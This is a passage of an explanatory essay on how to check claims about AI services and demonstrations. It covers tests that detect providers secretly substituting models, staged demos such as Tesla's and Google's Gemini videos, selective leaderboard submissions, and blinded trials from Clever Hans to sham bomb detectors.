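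Next she scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The score that worked best in the study simply counts the positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the service returns plain text. She then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two collections of answers. In words, it is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two of the service's answers, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and one of the service's. In symbols:

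MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference model P, y and y′ are answers from the service Q, k is the similarity score and E is an average over pairs. Suppose two answers from P agree at 10 percent of positions on average, as do two answers from Q, but an answer from P and one from Q agree at only 6 percent. The distance is then 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.08. If all three averages were 10 percent, the distance would be zero.

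Small samples rarely give a distance of exactly zero, so the last step is to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce. The tester pools all 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 250 and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 99 percent of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the service's answers are distributed differently from the reference's.

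In trials, the test detected quantisation or watermarking a median of 77.4 percent of the time with ten answers per prompt. It always detected a swap between two different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. At the 1 percent false-positive rate they used, fewer than one would be expected to be flagged by chance. Each audit cost under a dollar. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection.

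A flag does not prove fraud, because quantisation, a watermark or a badly set parameter can also produce one. But some deviations were as large as those between entirely different models, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect the output.

### Unofficial resellers

The problem looks worse among unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. The team tested 24 endpoints at three of the services from September to December 2025.

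The team's main tool was fingerprinting, which involves sending a model carefully chosen questions and finding the closest match among known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini, at slightly more than OpenAI's official price, most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model. Price did not predict how far accuracy fell. In a trial on the team's own endpoints, fingerprinting missed 5 percent of swaps and wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine endpoints. Model equality testing missed 18.67 percent and wrongly flagged 4.67 percent.

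Fingerprinting is better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying what. Two services' versions of GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, another small model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3 percent there, so the two services were probably not running GLM-4-9B. By contrast, all three services' versions of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint but answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 percent for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were using the real model but had reduced the reasoning it does before answering.

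The chip trade has had a similar problem with counterfeits. A white paper from the SIA, the US semiconductor trade association, lists long waits and rising prices among the conditions that let them spread. Researchers likewise turn to unofficial model sellers because of high prices and restricted access.

### When the comparison fails

Many providers add their own hidden instructions to each request, which change the wording of the answers without changing the model. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that text-based tests can then falsely indicate that an honest provider has substituted another model. It proposes comparing which software tools a model chooses in set situations, a method that distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its evaluation.

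A dishonest provider can defeat the comparison by diverting only some requests to another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses providers that swap models at random and others that recognise test questions and send those to the real model, much as Nate allegedly gave investors' orders priority. Random diversion is hard to detect because the distance (MMD) is proportional to the square of the share of requests diverted. If a provider diverts 10 percent of requests, the distance in the example falls from 0.08 for a complete swap to 0.0008, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

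A tester can still find the substitute's answers by checking each answer individually. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider's unusual settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute used for only some requests makes a few answers stand out. With 200 requests, the older comparisons had no power to detect that 10 percent were diverted to a substitute once they allowed for the same honest settings. An API-TAIL audit of that size costs less than 16 cents, but the tester needs the claimed model's weights to score the answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a reseller with a trusted endpoint, and estimates the share of diverted requests by finding the mix of candidate models that best explains the answers.

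All these comparisons need a genuine copy of the model, or at least a trusted supplier. If the developer of a closed model secretly serves its own customers a cheaper version, outsiders have no original to compare it with. Customers can compare this month's answers with last month's, but that reveals only a change, and last month's model may already have been the cheaper one. Researchers are looking for ways around this. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check, without a reference copy, how much reasoning a service does. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a check that uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display.

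When a company passes off a rival's model as its own new one, testers also have no reference for the claimed model. They can still compare it with the suspected original, as Cao suggested with the chip's specifications and as Reflection's critics did with Claude's tokens. This works only if someone guesses the right original.

### Opening the box

Hardware buyers can open a product to check who made it. When the electronics retailer SparkFun received chips falsely labelled as Atmel's, Atmel's own laboratory opened some of them and found another manufacturer's name in the silicon, where sanding the casing couldn't remove it. In *Dear ON Semiconductor*, an open letter on SparkFun's website, Seidle asks that manufacturer what the chips were. Text from an AI model carries no such mark, and a server can switch models between two requests, whereas a chip stays the same.

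Tracing parts carries over to AI better. A company that secretly relies on another firm's model will have invoices and network traffic from using it. A company that trained its own will have records of the computers it used and the intermediate versions it saved. Outsiders rarely see these records, and documents are only as reliable as their source. Chen had certificates, for example, and Zhang and colleagues saw resellers put "model verification passed" badges on their price lists.

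Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software or model it is running, is the closest AI equivalent to opening the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When the server loads a model, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the weights and of the program that runs them. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprint so that the provider cannot replay an old statement. The customer then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one the model's developer published.

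Attestation would deal with both weaknesses of the statistical tests. The customer needs the developer's fingerprint but no copy of the model, so the method could work for closed models. If the attested program also encrypts or signs every answer, the provider can't divert one request in ten without the customer noticing. Attestation would also have shown whether Reflection's hosted version was running the weights that Shumer had released.

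But the provider has to agree to attestation, and everyone has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the security of its keys. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they were far too slow for large language models when Gao and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. The fingerprint must also cover the whole program, or a provider could attest to a small program that forwards every question to somebody else's model. Attestation identifies the running file but not who made it. A company could download a free model, rename it, publish its fingerprint and pass every check, and someone would still have to recognise the original to expose this.

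## Chosen takes and prepared conditions

A company can film its own machine, with nobody steering it, and still mislead people about how well it works. It can publish only the attempt that went well, or arrange the surroundings so that most attempts go well. Checks for hidden operators and relabelled products don't detect this kind of staging.

### The arithmetic of a good take

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that no attempt affects the next. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of getting at least one good take is:

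P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A robot that folds a shirt properly one time in five has about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one good fold in ten attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Good take within 10 tries | Good take within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |

Even the robot in the bottom row has a 95 percent chance of at least one good take in 299 takes, which is about seven and a half hours of filming at ninety seconds a take.

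The formula also shows how much evidence viewers lose when they don't know the number of takes. If a company promises to publish a single take whatever happens, a success is 4.75 times as likely from a robot that works 95 percent of the time as from one that works 20 percent of the time. If the company publishes the best of ten takes, a success is only about 1.1 times as likely from the better robot.

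A long run of successes is better evidence, though weaker than it looks. If 20 recorded runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a system that succeeds 86 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 consecutive successes. These calculations also assume that no runs were left out. A team whose robot succeeds one time in five could record 100 runs and show only 20 successful ones.

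Unlike choosing the best take, preparing the conditions raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but only during the demonstration. When Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, the model it was selling could not produce the speech that Steve Jobs wanted. Gizmodo's *Pretty Much All Tech Demos Are Fake as Hell* recounts that the engineers used a machine with 512K of memory, which Apple did not sell until later that year. The truck maker Nikola used gravity to move its truck, filming it as it rolled down a hill.

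### Tesla's drive to Palo Alto

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself through California streets and finding a parking space. The opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself" (Boing Boing, 2023). Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter with the words "no human input at all", according to CBS News' *Tesla engineer says company faked "full autopilot" video*.

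The public learned how Tesla had made its 2016 self-driving video only after more than six years, through a lawsuit over a former Apple engineer's death in a Tesla in 2018. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified under oath for the case in July 2022, and Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. InsideEVs' *Tesla Staged 2016 Self-Driving Demo Video, Senior Engineer Testifies* summarises his account. The team chose a route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto and made a 3D map of it. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and the car crashed into a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking itself. Fortune (2023) notes that neither Tesla nor Musk mentioned these failures in the video or in public.

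Elluswamy said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could have in 2016. The Drive points out that Musk had reportedly told staff the publicity would describe a future ability, but the caption used the present tense.

The video was staged if taken as a claim about the prototype, but fake for buyers who thought they were watching the product on sale. The prototype may well have driven the published route without help, since InsideEVs reports that the interventions happened in test runs. But the system in customers' cars could not stop at a red light and set off again at green, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023).

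Driverless taxi companies also use detailed maps, so the map alone would not have been a fault. But their maps cover the whole area they serve, and Tesla had mapped only the route it demonstrated. Letting a passenger choose the destination would have exposed this limit immediately. With a count of the test runs, viewers would also have known how often the car completed even the mapped route.

### Google's Gemini video

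Google launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, Gemini seems to watch a person's hands as they draw, play games and shuffle cups, and to comment aloud without delay. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes the small print: "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity."

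That gave viewers little idea of what Google had done. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked, Google said it had made the film "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text," Deseret News (2023) reports. Gemini had received no speech or video.

Google published many of the prompts in a post for developers on the day of the launch. In the post, *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) gives Gemini photographs of a hand one at a time. Gemini describes the open palm as a right hand, the fist as a person knocking on a door, and the two raised fingers as the number two. It recognises rock, paper, scissors only after seeing all three pictures together with a typed question that ends "Hint: it's a game." In the film, the voice names the game in response to the hand gestures, without being given a hint.

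The cup game involved more help. Chen first typed an explanation of the three positions, then gave two worked examples, each with a picture of the swap and a line of text giving the ball's new position. Gemini then correctly handled a third swap in the same format. Chen adds that Gemini won't always succeed, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it.

Google's executives defended the film. Fortune (2023) quotes Sissie Hsiao, who ran the company's chatbot and voice assistant, calling it "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. Her defence is fair for the claim that Gemini could reason about pictures, and The Decoder (2023) agrees that the film showed the underlying abilities. But it does not cover what most viewers would have concluded, that they could talk to Gemini while it watched them, because no such product existed.

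The film was poor evidence of what Google's AI could do at the time, and of whether it would soon handle live video. By 2025 Google's phone app could hold a spoken conversation about live video from the camera, so someone who had concluded from the scandal that the ability was a fantasy would have been wrong within two years.

### The interception of June 1984

Some of the best-known accusations of fakery concern a test whose main result was real. On 10 June 1984, after three earlier flights had missed, the US Army destroyed a mock nuclear warhead in space by ramming it, in its Homing Overlay Experiment programme. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an official Army account, describes how the test worked. A Minuteman missile carried the target from California towards the Marshall Islands. About 20 minutes into its flight, the Army launched the interceptor, which used an infrared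 sensor to find the target and opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes just before impact. They collided at a combined speed of more than four miles per second.

In August 1993 The New York Times, citing four unnamed members of the Reagan administration, reported that officials had rigged the test. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) repeated the allegation that beacons on the two missiles had guaranteed the hit. One source said Congress would have cut hundreds of millions of dollars from the project if the test had failed. John Pike, a long-standing critic of missile defence, said the only thing left to debate was how the programme had faked it.

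The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, then reviewed the records. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that the Pentagon had a plan to mislead the Soviet Union about American defences. For the first two flights, it was ready to make a near miss look like a hit. The plan did not affect the outcome of either flight, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. The Pentagon never told Congress about it.

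The fourth flight produced a real hit. GAO found that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target, and that the interceptor had followed its own infrared sensor. Some of the deception hardware was still on the target but did not interfere. A beacon helped people on the ground track the target, but the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon.

GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier to see. Its infrared signal was 110 percent stronger than the realistic one first planned. GAO considered this reasonable, since the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, but the Pentagon had not reported it to Congress. The extra brightness did little to help the interceptor steer into an object closing at four miles per second, which was the main achievement, but it made the test much weaker evidence that the sensor could find a real Soviet warhead.

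Both sides overstated their case. Pike was wrong about the beacon. The Eagle's account quotes the investigators' conclusion that nobody had rigged the test, but leaves out the deception plan and the brighter target. The hit also did not establish how reliable the weapon was, because one success in four flights is compatible with a success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent, even before allowing for the repairs between flights.

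Later claims about missile defence were less accurate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) covers seven interceptor tests from 1990 to 1992. The programme's managers had called five of them successes, but GAO judged that they had inaccurately described some results of four of the seven. For example, they had called one test 90 percent successful after reducing its objectives.

### Testers who do not build the weapon

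Congress had already acted on the general problem in 1983, when it created a Pentagon office for operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a weapon under conditions as close to combat as possible. The office's director answers to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the military branch buying the weapon. GAO's *Better Planning And Management Of Threat Simulators And Aerial Targets* (1983) called such trials the best peacetime measure of a weapon's worth in combat, but warned that they need targets that closely resemble the enemy's. GAO (1984) found a further weakness in an existing programme of joint tests, which depended on weapons developers and the armed services for expertise, planning and money.

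GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* describes how the director sets testing policy and monitors all operational testing in the department. The armed services run the trials, but the director approves the plans for major weapons. The law largely keeps the manufacturer's staff out of the trials, so its engineers can't help a weapon pass. Before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production, the director must tell Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The office also publishes an annual report on the programmes it oversees. It has no power to cancel a weapon, but its reporting can make a bad result hard to hide.

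In a memo signed on 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The remaining staff would be 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Pentagon said the office had been doing redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office's legal duties stayed the same, so about half as many staff had to review the plans and watch the trials.

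A company buying an AI system can copy much of this method without a law requiring it. It can have its own employees, rather than the vendor's engineers, run the system on work the vendor has not seen, and have the results sent directly to whoever decides on the purchase. It can also make payment depend on the results, which gives the trial some of the force of the military's production rule.

### How roboticists count trials

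Robotics researchers face a smaller version of the same problem, because they usually test their own robots. A team can fool itself without hiding anything, for example by stopping as soon as its new method is ahead. Fixing the number of trials beforehand prevents this. Running the competing methods in random order keeps one of them from getting all the good light or the freshly calibrated arm. Blinding also helps. If the person who lays out a shirt for the robot doesn't know which software will fold it, she can't favour one by smoothing out the creases.

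The Toyota Research Institute used these precautions in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers tested whether a robot learns a task better if its model has first trained on many other tasks. They trained models on nearly 1,700 hours of robot data, fine-tuned them for particular tasks, and compared them with models trained only on the one task. They ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, they typically gave each model 50 attempts at a task, shuffled the order, matched the starting positions of the objects, and did not tell the operators which model was running.

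After fine-tuning, the broadly trained models performed better overall and were more robust to changed conditions. They could learn some new tasks with a third to a fifth of the data. Without fine-tuning, their advantage was inconsistent. The team also warned that many robotics papers rely on so few trials that their results may reflect noise.

Fewer attempts generally give a wider confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates that fits the results reasonably well. Eight successes in ten attempts fit a true rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent, while 40 successes in 50 attempts narrow the range to about 67 to 89 percent.

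These methods would have detected the chosen take and the operator's help. They don't show how a robot will perform in a kitchen unlike the laboratory, and a team could still run several careful studies and publish only the most flattering one. Registering the plan publicly before the first trial would make this selective publication harder.

### When the best of many is a fair score

Developers of AI models can make thousands of attempts for little money, so they can easily pick the best ones. A common measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each problem would score 20 percent at pass@1 and about 89 percent at pass@10. A headline that gives only the pass@10 score would make the model look more than four times as good.

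The higher score can still be useful. If a program can recognise a correct answer, as when software has to pass a set of tests, a user can let the model try repeatedly and keep the answer that works. Similarly, a theorem needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail first. Finding a correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. At $2 an attempt and a 20 percent success rate, each solution costs an average of $10, which may be a good price.

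A best-of-many claim is fair when the developer states the number of attempts and the total cost, and explains how it picked the winner. If it used the answer key, customers with new problems can't do the same. A fair report might read: "The model solved 60 of 100 problems at least once in 32 attempts each, at $4 an attempt, or $128 a problem. We chose the answers using automatic tests. Single attempts succeeded 21 percent of the time."

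For many jobs, the failures matter as much as the successes. An assistant that handles each payment correctly 90 percent of the time has only about a 35 percent chance of getting ten in a row right. Its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is close to 100 percent, but that figure is almost useless to a customer who needs every payment handled correctly.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

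A company can also make many versions of a model, test them all and publish the score of one. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead wins under 52 percent.

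The problem had drawn attention in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 243 models and about two million votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google had tested between January and March. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they abandoned. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

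The main objection is statistical. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of several tends to be one that was lucky. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of k will on average beat the mean by a multiple of their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread:

expected best score ≈ average + c × standard deviation

Here c is about 1.5 for ten variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. By this formula, the spread would be about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second, so the two figures can't both describe the same set of variants.

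The team also tried this on the site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and that its own analysis found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It added that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that all companies could test variants if Arena had room. It also argued that new votes after release soon remove any advantage gained by luck.

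Arena is right that the gap between the copies is ordinary noise, but this does not answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise. How much the company gains depends on why the variants differ. If they are equally good, only luck separates them, and new votes will correct the published score. If voters really do prefer some variants, the winner's advantage will last, though it may reflect a more appealing style instead of greater ability. Arena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response ignored the unpublished scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how good the companies' models were in general.

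The site has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025 LMArena, as it was then called, began marking scores "provisional" until they had 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel. That September it introduced a broader "preliminary" label for any model a company had tested anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Under the Arena policy of April 2026, a company that gets a score through an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the model is the one it will sell.

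The policy still lets companies test several variants and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but it has done neither. In its 2025 policy, the site promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, but the 2026 version mentions only sharing portions of the data. A reader can therefore see that a new score is preliminary, but not whether the model was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

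Selection can also make a good model look worse. In June 2026 the site launched a leaderboard for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. One score measured how quickly an agent recovered from command-line errors, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. Another measured how often an agent fixed its mistakes after a user pointed them out, which gave careless agents more chances to score. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site changed both measures in the autumn to count work that agents got right the first time.

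## Demonstrations that a dummy would pass

A company can publish every attempt and still mislead people if the component that supposedly produces the results contributes nothing. The person holding the device may be supplying the answer, or the task may be one that anything would pass. Blinding and dummy controls, used together, expose this. Blinding keeps the operator, the judge or both from knowing the right answer during a trial. A dummy control replaces the component with something that can't do the task, such as a coin toss. If the results are just as good with the dummy, the component wasn't producing them.

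### Clever Hans

In 1904 crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him like a schoolchild, with wooden pins and a counting frame. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot and seemed able to add, read, spell and name musical notes. That September a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the zoo looked for tricks and found none.

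The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes the experiments that explained the horse's success. In one, he held up number cards that only Hans could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8 percent of 49 trials. When the questioner had also seen the card, Hans was right in 98 percent of 42 trials. To test addition, the horse's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing both numbers, he got 29 of 31.

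Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, which ruled out the excuse that Hans was tired or upset by strange conditions. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. Hans began tapping when a questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly at the right number. Von Osten made these movements without knowing it.

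Pfungst confirmed the explanation by stooping without asking a question, and Hans still tapped. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the twentieth tap, Hans tapped 20 times. Hans therefore didn't need arithmetic to perform, though he was remarkably good at noticing movements that most people missed.

The commission had also tried some questions whose answers the questioner did not know, so blinding can fail if experimenters do it carelessly. With smaller blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72 percent of those. Anyone who included those among the blind trials would have concluded that Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone. A bystander who knows the answer can also spoil a blind test. Of 14 calendar questions, Hans got four right, all on dates whose weekday his keeper, who was present,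 happened to know.

### Sham bomb detectors

Several companies have sold detectors that depended on the same kind of unconscious movement. A typical one has a handle and a freely swinging antenna that is supposed to turn towards hidden explosives or drugs. A slight tilt of the hand swings the antenna, so it tends to point where the user expects to find something.

One of the first was the Quadro Tracker, which an American company sold in the 1990s. Houston Press reports that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found that the device's antenna was an ordinary radio antenna that the user could easily point anywhere. The "locator cards" that supposedly tuned it to a substance were coated paper. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, a company that trained sniffer dogs endorsed the device but later said the training session it attended "was staged".

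James McCormick, a British businessman, sold more than 7,000 of his ADE devices to the Iraqi government and others for $2,500 to $30,000 each. Each cost him less than $50 and had a disconnected antenna. Hone (2013), the judge who sentenced him to ten years in prison in *R -v- James McCormick*, found that the devices detected explosives no better than chance. Hone accepted that nobody could link a particular death to them, but concluded that the false sense of security they gave had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries.

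The people using such devices often believed in them. Mexico's armed forces had hundreds of GT200s, a similar British detector, and newspapers reported hundreds of successful searches. But soldiers tend to search places they already suspect, so some searches would succeed even if the detector did nothing.

In October 2011 a judge ordered a proper test of the GT200, because its readings had helped to bring a drug case. The physicists Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013) ran the test and describe it in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*. They used eight identical cardboard boxes in an empty ballroom, and a sample of more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets. One soldier and one physicist hid the sample, and another pair searched for it.

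For each trial, the hiding team tossed a coin three times to pick one of eight boxes at random. Their soldier put the sample in that box, and the team left through one door. The searchers came in through another, so the two teams never met during a trial. The searching soldier chose a box with the GT200, marked it and left, and the hiding team came back to record his choice. As a dummy control, the searching soldier also tossed a coin three times to choose a second box.

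Before starting, the soldiers signed a statement that the GT200 should work under these conditions. They did four trials in which everyone saw where the sample went, and the detector found it every time. Someone guessing would get all four right about once in 4,000 attempts. In the 20 blind trials, the detector found the sample three times.

Sandia National Laboratories had obtained much the same result in 1998 with the DKL LifeGuard, which supposedly detected people through walls. A senior manager from the manufacturer operated the device while a person hid in one of five crates. Sandia reports that in the blind trials, neither the manager nor the investigators knew which crate held the person.

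| Method | Correct when the operator knew the location | Correct when he did not | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeGuard, five crates | 10 of 10 | 6 of 25 | 5 |
| GT200, eight boxes | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 2.5 |
| Coin tosses, eight boxes | not tried | 1 of 20 | 2.5 |

The GT200 got two more right than the coin, but that means little, because guessing gives three or more correct in about 46 percent of such tests. The soldiers blamed tiredness, the stairs and a smell of marijuana from an envelope. These excuses were weak, because the detector had just worked perfectly in the open trials in the same room. The one lapse in the blinding was that the soldiers swapped roles after every five trials and so learned the score. This couldn't help them find the sample, because each hiding place was decided by new coin tosses.

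### How many correct answers would have been enough

Thailand had bought 535 GT200 bomb detectors at $27,000 or more each. On 14 February 2010 its science ministry ran 20 trials with explosives in one of four boxes. The detector picked the right box four times, according to Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010).

Someone guessing would be right five times on average, but luck varies. The chance of getting at least k right is:

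P(at least k correct) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(20 − i), for i from k to 20

Here C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 trials succeed.

| Correct boxes | Chance that a guesser does at least this well |
|---|---|
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 8 | 10.2% |
| 9 | 4.1% |

Scientists commonly reject chance as an explanation only if it would produce a result at least that good less than 5 percent of the time. By that standard, the GT200 needed at least nine correct answers.

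With a pass mark of nine, a device that picked the right box 80 percent of the time would almost always have passed. A device that was right half the time would have passed about three tests in four, and one that was right 35 percent of the time would have passed only about one in four. Since a weak detector could easily have failed, a score of seven or eight would have called for more trials. A score of four did not, because even a detector that was right half the time would score that low in fewer than one test in 100.

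Reuters calls the test blind but not double-blind, so people near the operator may have known where the explosives were. Any hints from them would have raised the detector's score, but it still did no better than guessing.

In Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Stop Using Discredited Explosives Detector* (2010), the organisation's Asia director said the GT200 performed "worse than a roll of the dice". The test result doesn't support that, because someone guessing would score four or fewer about 41 percent of the time. But he had good reason to object to the detector's use, since lawyers told the organisation that about 10 percent of suspected insurgents since 2007 had been arrested on the basis of a GT200 reading. After the test the government stopped buying the detectors but did not ban them, and the armed forces said they would keep using theirs.

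Opening the device led to the same conclusion. A Thai government laboratory found two pieces of plastic with no electronic circuits, and "sensors" made of black paper, according to The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors*. Inspection works well when a device is empty, but it would have been less useful if the box had been full of real electronics that did nothing. The blind test would have worked just as well in that case.

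### Factoring a number with a penny

Some demonstrations of quantum computers would also work if coin flips replaced the quantum computer, although the physicists involved weren't selling fake detectors. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number N, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to get it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer do this quickly.

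To factor a number N with Shor's method, the user first picks a number a at random. When a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N, the remainders eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle is called the period, r. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then 7 again, so the period is 4. The numbers a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1 usually share factors with N. Here they are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. Only finding the period requires a quantum computer, and the rest is easy on an ordinary one.

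Experimenters can make the quantum part much easier by choosing a convenient a. For N = 15 and a = 11, the period is only 2, because 11² is 121, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. A circuit that finds a period of 2 needs just two qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, however large N is. But anyone who has such an a can usually get the factors of N from a − 1 and a + 1. Here those are 10 and 12, which share the factors 5 and 3 with 15. For a large N, finding such an a is as hard as factoring N, unless you already know the factors. Physicists call a circuit simplified this way "compiled".

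Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013), in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer*, showed that a convenient base *a* exists for every product of two different odd primes. They also noticed that the compiled circuit outputs a random bit, so a coin could replace the quantum computer. They "factored" RSA-768, a 232-digit number whose factors were already public, by tossing a penny 20 times, and did the same for a 20,000-bit number with a quarter.

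Smolin and colleagues argued that all factoring experiments up to then had relied to some extent on already knowing the answer. They proposed judging such experiments by the length of the period found rather than the size of the number factored. A circuit that can find only a period of 2 has almost no way to be wrong, while one that could find many different periods has to find the right one among them.

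Geller and Zhou (2013), in *Factoring 51 and 85 with 8 qubits*, did not regard running their circuits as genuine factoring, because the circuits used the fact that every period for 51 and 85 is a power of two. But they considered the circuits a "quasi-legitimate" test of period finding, because the circuits could detect periods of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and so could give a wrong answer.

They also saw that a dummy could pass part of this test. When the period is 16, a working circuit and one ruined by noise both produce all 16 possible outputs equally often. Their remedy was to start half of the qubits in a different state. A working circuit should then give four zeros every time, while the ruined one should still give random outputs.

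### A home computer, an abacus and a dog

Larger "records" followed. In the partly satirical paper *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched them with much simpler equipment. For one record, a team had used a D-Wave machine to factor ten 2,048-bit numbers, a size used for real RSA keys. But the two factors of each number differed by only 2 or 6, which proper RSA software would never allow.

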